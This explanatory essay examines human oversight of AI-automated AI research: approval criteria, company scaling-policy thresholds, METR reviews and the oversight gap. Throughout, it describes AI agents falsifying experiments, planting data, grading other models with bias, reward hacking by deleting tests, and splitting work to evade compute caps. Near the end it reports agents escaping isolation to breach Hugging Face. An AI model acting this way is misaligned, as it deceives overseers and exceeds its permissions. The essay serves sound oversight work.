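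Clymer and colleagues recommend that by this point a developer's own staff should thoroughly understand how the developer trains and tests its systems and establishes that they are safe. Agents that had acquired harmful goals could falsify a safety experiment, plant those goals in training data, or fail to report bad behaviour when asked to grade another model. Staff should therefore not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

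The second safeguard is a set of tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. These could include monitoring and limits on the computing power available to each experiment. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, the tools must keep working even if an agent tries to defeat them. Developers should also have a plan for restricting agents that behave suspiciously and, if necessary, shutting them down.

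The other threshold is more extreme. Developers reach it when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that AI may never reach this point.

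Before it does, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. A stolen system might keep improving, either through the thief's work or on its own.

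The thresholds are not binding, and the paper describes them as communication tools. Developers should still start preparing the safety practices early, because most of them take more than two years.

Three of the safeguards help people find out what is happening and the fourth prevents theft, but none specifies who must approve which decision. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", and their four recommendations do not define them.

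### What makes approval meaningful

There is no accepted standard for meaningful approval. The criteria proposed here concern what the approver knows, how much time they have, and whether they can refuse.

Approvers should be able to explain what will change, what evidence supports the change, and how it might go wrong. They also need evidence that does not come only from the system that proposed the change. If an agent runs the experiments, selects the results and writes the summary, the approver sees only what the agent included. Access to the raw records helps, and so does having someone else repeat at least one important result.

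Some relevant facts may not be known to anyone. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors that models may be aware of its evaluations and that this seriously limits its ability to assess their safety. Someone who approves a model on the basis of test results needs to know how informative those results are. If nobody knows, the approver should be free to refuse for that reason.

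The time an approver needs depends on the decision. Suppose an agent proposes a new reward for coding tasks. To check it, an engineer might spend an hour reading the change and about four hours examining the 50 answers that score highest under it, at five minutes each. She might then repeat one experiment overnight and look at the result in the morning, so the review would take roughly two working days. If the company gives her half an hour, she can check that the proposal looks sensible, but not whether a model could earn the reward without doing the task. If her time runs out before she approves the proposal, it should lapse, because otherwise proposals would pass whenever the approver was too busy to review them.

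For an approver to have the power to refuse, the system must be unable to proceed without approval, and the approver must not lose a bonus or a promotion for withholding it. Even an approver who is formally free to refuse will find it very hard if the company has already paid for a run, announced the model and promised it to customers. The company therefore has to get approval before it makes commitments that depend on it.

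Human approval of an AI system's proposals can become a formality. People who have accepted a hundred good proposals will probably read the next one less carefully. A long record without refusals doesn't show whether this has happened, since the proposals may all have been good. A company can test for it by adding proposals with known faults to the queue. If the approver catches only 3 out of 20, approval offers little protection.

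This test is better at revealing poor approval than at confirming good approval, so a perfect result is not conclusive. An approver who would catch only 86% of such faults in the long run still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. A capable system might also produce faults that nobody at the company thought to plant.

### One research project, decision by decision

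The following division of authority has four levels and is an illustration, not any company's policy. At the "act alone" level, the system needs no approval within a fixed budget. At the "act with review" level, it can go ahead, but a person checks the work soon afterwards and can undo it. At the "propose" level, it has to wait for a person's decision. At the "never act" level, it may not even draft the change for a person to sign, although it can report problems and answer questions.

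| Decision | Authority of the AI system | Reserved for people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Propose; act alone on small experiments within an approved direction | Choosing the direction and its computing budget |
| Changing training data | Act with review, under approved rules | Setting the rules and checking samples |
| Changing rewards | Propose | Approving every change before use |
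| Launching a large run | Propose | Starting the run |
| Judging safety tests | Act with review when running tests and flagging results | Deciding whether the model passes |
| Editing monitoring | Never act | Writing and installing changes |
| Approving a successor | Never act | The whole decision |

A person needs to approve a decision in advance if the company cannot easily undo it, or if it changes the next model's goals or how well people can monitor the system. Most small experiments meet neither condition, so the agents can run them alone.

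Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long programming jobs. An agent proposes three research directions, and a research lead chooses one and sets a computing budget. Within that budget, agents run 200 small experiments without asking anyone. A person repeats a few of them to check for falsified results, which would distort every later choice.

The best result comes from a reward for passing tests quickly, and the agent proposes using it for the main run. The engineer who reviews the highest-scoring answers notices that some pass by deleting the difficult tests. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. The engineer refuses the change until someone adds tests that the model cannot see or edit.

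Agents filter the training data under rules that a person has approved, and a reviewer reads samples of what they kept and removed. Sampling works well for common faults, but if one document in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one. It is therefore weak protection against the rare, deliberately planted data that Clymer and colleagues worry about. For data that the agents write themselves, a cautious company might lower their authority to the "propose" level until it has better reason to trust them.

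An agent prepares the settings for the main run and estimates its cost, and a person starts the run with credentials that no agent can use. Halfway through, the monitoring software begins to raise false alarms and slows everything down. An agent could probably fix the software in minutes. Under the rule, it instead reports the fault and a person writes the repair. This causes a delay, but an error in this code could hide all later errors.

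After training, agents run the safety tests and flag worrying answers. People read the flagged answers and a random sample of those the agents judged harmless, since a biased grader would leave the worst cases unflagged. They then decide whether the model passes. Before the company uses the new model in its own research, a group of people who did not lead the project decides whether to allow it. The group may use evidence from the old model, but the old model takes no part in the decision. Some proposals would add a waiting period before the new model may do such work.

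### Splitting work to stay below a line

Any limit on size gives people and agents a reason to divide the work. Suppose a company requires approval for runs of more than 1,000 processor-hours. An agent that starts 20 runs of 900 hours each uses 18,000 hours without approval. An agent that isn't trying to evade the rule might do the same, because breaking a large job into small ones is good engineering.

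The company can respond by counting each project's total over a period, across all the agents working on it. A cap of 5,000 hours a week would stop the agent during its sixth run. The detection tools Clymer and colleagues recommend would support such a rule, because the company would need to know which agent used which computers and for what purpose.

A computing budget does not prevent small changes from adding up. Suppose the agents may change up to 1% of the training data at a time without prior approval. After 30 changes, up to 30% of the data could be different, although each change looked minor. Reviewers who compare each version only with the one before it will not see the total. They should also compare it with the last version that a person approved. The rule should limit the total change since that approved version as well as the change at each step.

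Tracking totals works for quantities that the company can measure. The share of changed documents is easy to count, but changing a small share may have a large effect, and there is no agreed measure of how far a reward has moved from its original purpose. A full human review on a fixed date, however small the changes appear, would catch some of what the measurements miss. Splitting a large change into small ones therefore makes a limit harder to enforce, but a company that tracks totals can still prevent the crudest forms of splitting.

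### Anthropic's statements to investors

Anthropic addressed human control of AI research in the documents for its planned sale of shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. A week later it amended the filing to say that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

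UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report on the amended filing. In the filing, Anthropic says it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. The company is considering updating its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to preserve human control over frontier development. Requiring human approval for certain research decisions would be a natural way to do this.

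Anthropic's statement to investors is significant because the company already has Claude lead about a quarter of its AI research. But the statement is an expectation, and Anthropic could revise it when it has a more capable model. It also concerns fully autonomous development, so it leaves room for a process in which people keep only a small role. The word "meaningful" has the same gap here as in the discussion of the Beijing statement. The planned update would become a real limit on authority if it listed the decisions that need approval and gave approvers the information and time they need, and the power to refuse.

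Companies write these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, by warning investors of whatever might go wrong. The prospectus is a draft that may still change, and Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* is the third amendment. On 5 November, in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that a forthcoming report would include new steps to strengthen the company's safety and security practices.

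According to UA.News, Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration in research promptly and might fail to do so again. A rule that required human approval only after the company detected an acceleration could therefore start too late. A standing list of decisions reserved for humans avoids this problem, and the company can lengthen the list when research speeds up.

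The filing also shows why refusal would be hard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. According to Wang and Soni, the company also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier. An employee who refused to approve a successor would hold up the company's main source of growth.

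Such a refusal would be more secure if only people without a financial interest could overturn it. Anthropic has a body of this general kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board. However, thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust also does not review research, so the company would have to create a separate procedure for appeals.

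### Rivals that ignore the limit

A company may accept all of this and still fear that a competitor will not. Wang and Soni report that some analysts and experts doubt any leading AI company would slow down if doing so gave its rivals an advantage. thezvi likewise concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not pace its development on its own.

How much time a company loses to human approvals depends on which decisions it reserves for people. In a hypothetical 84-day development cycle, four approvals that stop all work for a total of 12 days would extend the cycle to 96 days. A rival without approvals would then complete eight cycles in the time the company completes seven. That is a modest disadvantage for one model, but it grows with every cycle. The loss is smaller if agents can do other useful work during the approvals. Requiring an hour of human review for each of 1,000 small experiments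 would be much worse, since it would take one person about 25 working weeks.

A company can therefore reserve a few important decisions for people, at least for a while, without falling far behind rivals that do not. If the race is close, though, even 12 days may seem too long, and the company will be tempted to shorten the reviews until they are a formality. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this pressure, provided outsiders could check that all of them followed it.

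Such a rule would eventually have to include China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by a US nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI, quotes a warning from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. TC260 sees a trend towards recursive self-improvement and says it is uncertain whether people will be able to anticipate and control where it leads. The warning is evidence that concern about the problem extends beyond Western researchers, but it does not bind Chinese companies.

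The US and Chinese governments have already endorsed one limit on the authority of AI. MIRI notes that in November 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement concerns a single, rare decision that governments make, and each government has strong reasons of its own to keep control of it. Decisions about AI research are far more numerous, and private companies make them out of public view and can profit by delegating them. An agreement about a few large steps, such as starting the biggest training runs and approving successors, would resemble the nuclear agreement more than a general ban on self-improvement would, and inspectors would have fewer events to check.

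## Company thresholds that call for stronger safeguards

A list of decisions reserved for people applies however capable a model is, but the largest AI companies also have policies that require stricter safeguards as their models improve. The company defines a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability or of acceleration in AI research, and names the safeguards it must have in place once it reaches that level. It also needs a test for the level and someone to decide whether the company has reached it.

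For example, a company might promise to record everything its AI agents do once a model can handle a junior researcher's job. Staff would test each new model on a set of junior-level tasks, and a safety officer would use the results to decide whether recording has to start. This can go wrong if the tasks don't represent the job well or if nobody has built the recording system in time. The officer may also be under pressure to conclude from a borderline result that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

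Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one of their purposes is to put pressure on the company itself. If a policy states that a model of a certain ability is unsafe to train without a certain safeguard, the company has a reason to build the safeguard quickly. Karnofsky thinks this can work even if the promise isn't ironclad, because failing to keep it would be embarrassing.

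### How three companies define the level

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The OpenAI and Google texts are more than a year old, and both companies may have revised them since.

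| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Acceleration: AI use makes AI progress substantially faster. Automation: a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
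| Baseline | The pace expected without much AI help, and the fastest sustained pace seen without it | 2024 | "Historical rates", with no period given |
| Safeguards | Security research, full logging, alignment assessments, reviewed risk reports | High: strong security. Critical: standards still to be written | Rising security levels, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Must development stop? | Only in situations that depend on competitors | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No fixed stopping point for training |

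A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Google's framework calls for one even when a model will be used only inside the company, if that use is at large scale.

The companies' thresholds differ widely. OpenAI would count a model as Critical if it helped produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and that pace lasted several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, so a company moving three times as fast as before could meet it but fall well short of OpenAI's. Google gives no number, so its staff must decide what "substantially" means.

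Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when a developer makes two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, a developer's effective training scale normally grows ninefold a year, with a factor of 3 from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The doubling counts only if automated research, rather than hiring or extra computers, plausibly explains a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The alternative condition is that models could replace the whole research staff, even if the AI labour costs up to five times as much as the people.

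The baseline has changed too. Zach Stein-Perlman quotes the 2025 wording, which compared progress with the average from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective training scale grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was a one-year increase of about $35^2$, or roughly 1,000-fold. The current text measures overall capabilities instead of training scale, and compares progress with the fastest rate over at least three model generations. On the same data, the fastest rate can't be lower than the average, so the new baseline alone makes the threshold harder to reach. But the switch to capabilities removes a fault in the older wording, under which a company could have reached the threshold just by buying computers faster.

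### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. For instance, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed an existing threshold only after it had put the matching safeguards in place and tested whether the model needed more.

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February. The new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that total risk depends on all developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models.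 Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has demonstrably strong safeguards. Anthropic would then wait until its own were as good. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race between secretive companies. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but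 it does not commit to doing so.

Another argument for flexibility, unrelated to competitors, is that nobody knows years ahead which tests will reveal a dangerous ability or which controls will work. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and its earlier testing schedule was too rigid as well. According to Anthropic (2026), one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff were improving how they drew out the model's full ability. The deadline had also pushed teams to test often instead of developing better tests, so the company extended it to six months.

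Critics think Anthropic gave up the useful part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one. He writes that the policy doesn't require a model to pass any check before release, and that a company that never plans for a pause may be unable to carry one out. He has some sympathy for the view that nobody can name every limit in advance. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader quoted Karnofsky's earlier hope that these policies would build wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions.

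Uncertainty about tests is a good reason to let a company change its tests, but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, because a company could choose its tests freely and still promise to stop if it had no convincing evidence of safety. The argument from competition supports dropping the promise only if rivals would continue at full speed and the company's absence from the frontier would do more harm than its pause did good. Anthropic's experience with test schedules is not evidence for either condition.

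### METR's two reviews

With the pledge gone, much depends on the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. METR reviewed the automated research section of the first report, from February 2026, and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could no longer use tests to show this, because models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised both the survey and the argument, which ignored how AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

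On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. Such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to start using a model, and it will be harder to get for models used only inside the company.

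Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem in February, when it wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed its older threshold for entry-level research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Applying a safeguard early avoids a long argument about exactly where a model stands, at least when the safeguard takes little effort, as a written report does. Halting development is more disruptive, so a company can't handle every doubtful case this way.

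Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) again concluded that the risk from automated research was low and that its models had not met the threshold. However, Benzinga reported in an article carried by Webull that Anthropic had become less confident because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, that is, to stop registering improvements.

METR's second review, published on 5 November, rated the risk as low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The risk can be low even if the threshold has been crossed, because the threshold concerns how fast models improve and is meant to give warning before the models themselves become dangerous.

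By then the indicators had moved further. METR's separate assessment, which included models that finished training after July, estimated a pace 1.9 times the earlier one. thezvi reports that Cotra, on reading the assessment, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. He adds that in September the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

### The determination of 10 November

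Five days after the METR reviews, Anthropic amended its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the second time. It now stated that it had met the threshold. The company was judging by its overall pace and by how capable it expected its next models to be, not by what current models had shown. Zinner, who compared the three versions of the filing, notes that Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

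One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Both statements can be true because Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models would improve by 10 points a year without much help from AI, and that this was also the fastest pace Anthropic had seen without such help. If the scores of current models show a pace of 18 points, the company has not observed a doubling, but it still meets the threshold if it expects the models now in development to bring the pace to 23. Meeting the threshold doesn't require Mythos 5.2 to be able to replace the research staff, and Anthropic wrote in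 the card that the model did not seem close to doing so.

FutureSearch is forecasting whether Anthropic will formally declare by May 2027 that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds. It, too, treats the filing as a strong sign that a declaration is coming, but not as the declaration itself.

Counting expectations makes sense for a policy of this kind because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is over, and safeguards that take months to build would then be late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected and when. The forecasts that METR saw are redacted, so, as Zinner points out, readers know the decision but lack enough evidence to judge it.

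### What the determination set in motion

The determination triggered the measures Anthropic had planned for this threshold but did not require it to stop training. Anthropic had already begun work on most of these measures or set goals for them. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

The most relevant measure for automated research is what Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company would collect logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It would also look for training data and methods that conflict with its constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Complete logs would address a known gap. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed an instance of unmonitored,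 unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

By April 2026, well before the determination, Anthropic had also launched unconventional security projects meant to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. In its alignment assessments, staff are to examine a model's internal computations as well as its behaviour, and to try to defeat their own testing methods. Anthropic also aims to have an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards on its released models than all the participants combined in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report such flaws.

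These plans fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the industry at the same threshold. It recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. No employee, including the chief executive, should be able to get around the controls. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence of their own safety. A plan to collect logs helps with such manipulation only if something other than the suspect systems can check the logs.

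The policy is unclear about outside review. The planned measures include risk reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. But elsewhere Anthropic requires full outside review only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning those it concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no current model has, this requirement might not yet apply. The promise to delay development covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so it could apply sooner, but only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that its competitors were well behind.

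Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. In a letter to investors, its founders accepted that safe development might require slower progress, particularly when AI systems are driving it, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day waiting period for new models and a delay to the next model's pretraining. The policy did not list either measure for this threshold.

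### Late signals and a moving line

An assessor who acts on the first sign of acceleration may mistake one good model for a trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the release of Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's published figures for such a case. If the change of pace began with Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. If it began with Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the old rate. Both estimates use the same data, but the first is below the threshold and the second is far above it. Data from more models would show which estimate was closer, but the company would be using those models for research in the meantime.

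The reporting schedule adds to the delay. A risk report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so the latest published information can be seven months old. thezvi estimates that Anthropic releases a model about every two months, so three or more could arrive in the meantime. But Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind. These analyses remove much of the delay, provided the company recognises the increase in capability or risk.

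A threshold based on pace can also miss a large change in who does the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold does not cover cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that progress would halve without AI, and AI doubled it back to the old rate. The threshold would not apply, because overall progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue instead of leading to an explosion, which is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement. But if AI systems did most of the research, people could lose track of it even at a steady pace, so it would still need stronger oversight.

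The July change took effect a week before the date to which METR's review of the August report applied. This timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company published the new wording with its reasons, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Still, Anthropic wants to keep training, and it also writes the definition and picks the tests. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on the risk assessment. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they need the approval of both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

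The November determination is some evidence that a company can judge against its own interest. Anthropic declared the threshold met nine days before its shares were due to start trading, although companies that sell shares also have legal reasons to disclose their risks. The declaration was easier to make because it did not require Anthropic to stop any work. Under the old pledge, the same finding could have forced Anthropic to halt until its safeguards were ready, which would have given the people deciding a much stronger reason to find that the evidence was not yet clear. A binding policy therefore needs someone other than the developer to make the determination, or at least have the power to overturn it.

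## Matching human oversight to the volume of automated work

Whoever decides that a company needs stronger safeguards, people still have to check the research itself, and AI systems can produce it much faster than people can read it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call the shortfall the oversight gap. If $D$ is the oversight that a research process needs (oversight demand) and $O$ is the oversight it gets (oversight achieved), the gap is

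$$G = D - O$$

Oversight capacity is separate from the amount of oversight a company actually does. It includes the expertise to understand the research, and the staff time and monitoring tools to control it. A company can have all of these and not use them, because review costs money and delays releases. For example, if five engineers each have eight hours a week for review but spend three of those hours on a product launch, the team has the capacity for 40 hours of review a week but does only 25.

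Automation can widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. The need grows when agents produce more code and experiments, when they make more errors than people would, or when faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Oversight weakens if the company employs fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. Results may also depend on mathematics that nobody on the staff can follow.

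But automation can also narrow the gap. Agents may become less error-prone than people, which would lower the demand for oversight. Agents also leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend this time making models more capable, which would raise demand again.

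A company can look for gaps in oversight by sampling AI-generated work, recording how thoroughly people reviewed it, and counting the defects found later. If defects become more common under the same level of review, the work probably needs more oversight. The company can also instruct an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its working environment and count how often the safeguards catch the sabotage. This test measures how well the safeguards work when they are switched on, but not whether they are switched on for every project.

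### Reviewing eight times as much code

Suppose a team merges 40 code changes a week and spends an hour reviewing each. Output then rises eightfold, as the amount of merged code per engineer did at Anthropic, but the team still has only 40 hours a week for review. It now has 320 changes to review and seven and a half minutes for each. If every change still needs an hour, the team is 280 hours of oversight short each week and would need seven more full-time reviewers to close the gap.

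Something similar seems to have happened in open-source AI projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. If reviewers had written the same number of comments, this increase in code would have cut the rate to about 35%. The comparison is rough, because the output figure is a median and the comment rates pool all changes, but it suggests that people's total attention grew little.

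Formal approval changed much less. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. A company that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have missed most of the decline. The main exception was 42 very active accounts, many of which probably rely on automation. At the lowest point, people reviewed under 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024.

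A team that can't review everything has to choose what to review. As an invented example, suppose that 16 of the 320 weekly changes contain a serious fault and that an hour's review of a faulty change always finds it. If the team reviews 40 changes at random, it finds two faults on average and misses 14. It has about an 89% chance of finding at least one, so it will soon know that it has a problem and roughly how large it is. A single planted fault would still have a seven-in-eight chance of being missed.

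The team could instead review the 40 changes that look most dangerous, such as those to reward code or monitoring. If these contain ten of the faults, reviewers find ten instead of two. They miss the six faults in changes that looked routine and learn nothing about the other 280 changes. The ranking should depend on which files a change affects, because an agent could otherwise avoid review by describing a new reward as a formatting fix.

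An AI reviewer can read all 320 changes. If it does as well as Claude did on the bugs behind Anthropic's past incidents, it finds about a third of the faults, or five. If it also flags 35 sound changes, people need the full 40 hours to check what it flagged. In this example, AI review finds fewer faults than ranking, but it may find some in changes that looked routine. A better model would find more, but an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and running it again would not remove them.

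A sensible team would combine the methods. It might spend 30 hours on changes that rank high or that the AI reviewer flagged, and 10 hours on a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the team would not know how much the other methods missed.

### When nobody can read the output

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that full automation would make the mismatch far worse. An agent on recent hardware can produce about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. If 1,000 researchers did nothing but read for 40 hours a week, at 250 words a minute, they would average about 100 million words a day, or about one word in 10,000 of the agents' output. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months, that share would fall to about one in a million after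 four years.

People would then depend on summaries written by AI. Lermen expects them to check less carefully once the first few summaries turn out to be right. He also doubts that monitors will always be able to read a model's reasoning, because an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt a design that doesn't reason in words. His most serious objection is that the dependence is circular, because human overseers would need an AI overseer they could trust, and alignment research has not yet produced one. He expects automation to speed up alignment research less than capabilities research.

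The best reply to Lermen is that oversight has never required people to read everything. Chan and colleagues, who were not answering Lermen, compare automated research with high-level programming languages. Programmers stopped writing the low-level instructions that a processor runs and now build more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. Similarly, a research director can judge a team's results without reading every notebook. Most of the trillion tokens would probably be intermediate steps and failed attempts, with far fewer important decisions.

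Even so, the summaries would have to be very short. The estimate of 20 million researchers at OpenAI assumes that a day's research work takes 500,000 tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens correspond to two million researcher-days. Summarizing each day in 500 words would produce a billion words, ten times what the 1,000 readers could manage. They would need summaries of summaries, and each round could omit a fault. The comparison with programming languages is also imperfect. A compiler, which translates a program for the processor, follows fixed rules that engineers can test, whereas a language model may leave out an important detail.

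The reply works best for violations that software can recognise without good judgement, such as an agent contacting a forbidden server. Lermen's objection is hard to answer when the monitor does need good judgement, for example to tell whether a new reward will teach a model the right behaviour. By his figures, people cannot read everything, but they could still control a short list of important decisions if they can check the evidence for those decisions independently.

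Investigators have already faced more records than they could easily read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks. Five people could finish in six weeks, roughly the time between the attack and METR's report, leaving no time to work out how the messages fitted together. Reading the agents' reasoning and actions as well would take much longer. An investigation this large needs AI to search and sort the records so that it can finish while the findings are still useful.

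OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI for such work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if an alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a company can afford to monitor everything by machine even when paying people to read it would be too expensive.

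Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar incidents, because OpenAI expanded it after learning of this one. A live case in September is better evidence. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In both cases a model had crossed a clear boundary, which is easier to detect than a subtly falsified experiment.

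OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity more broadly and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The company must have kept records to trace this activity afterwards, so at least part of what it needed for oversight was in place before anyone used it.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

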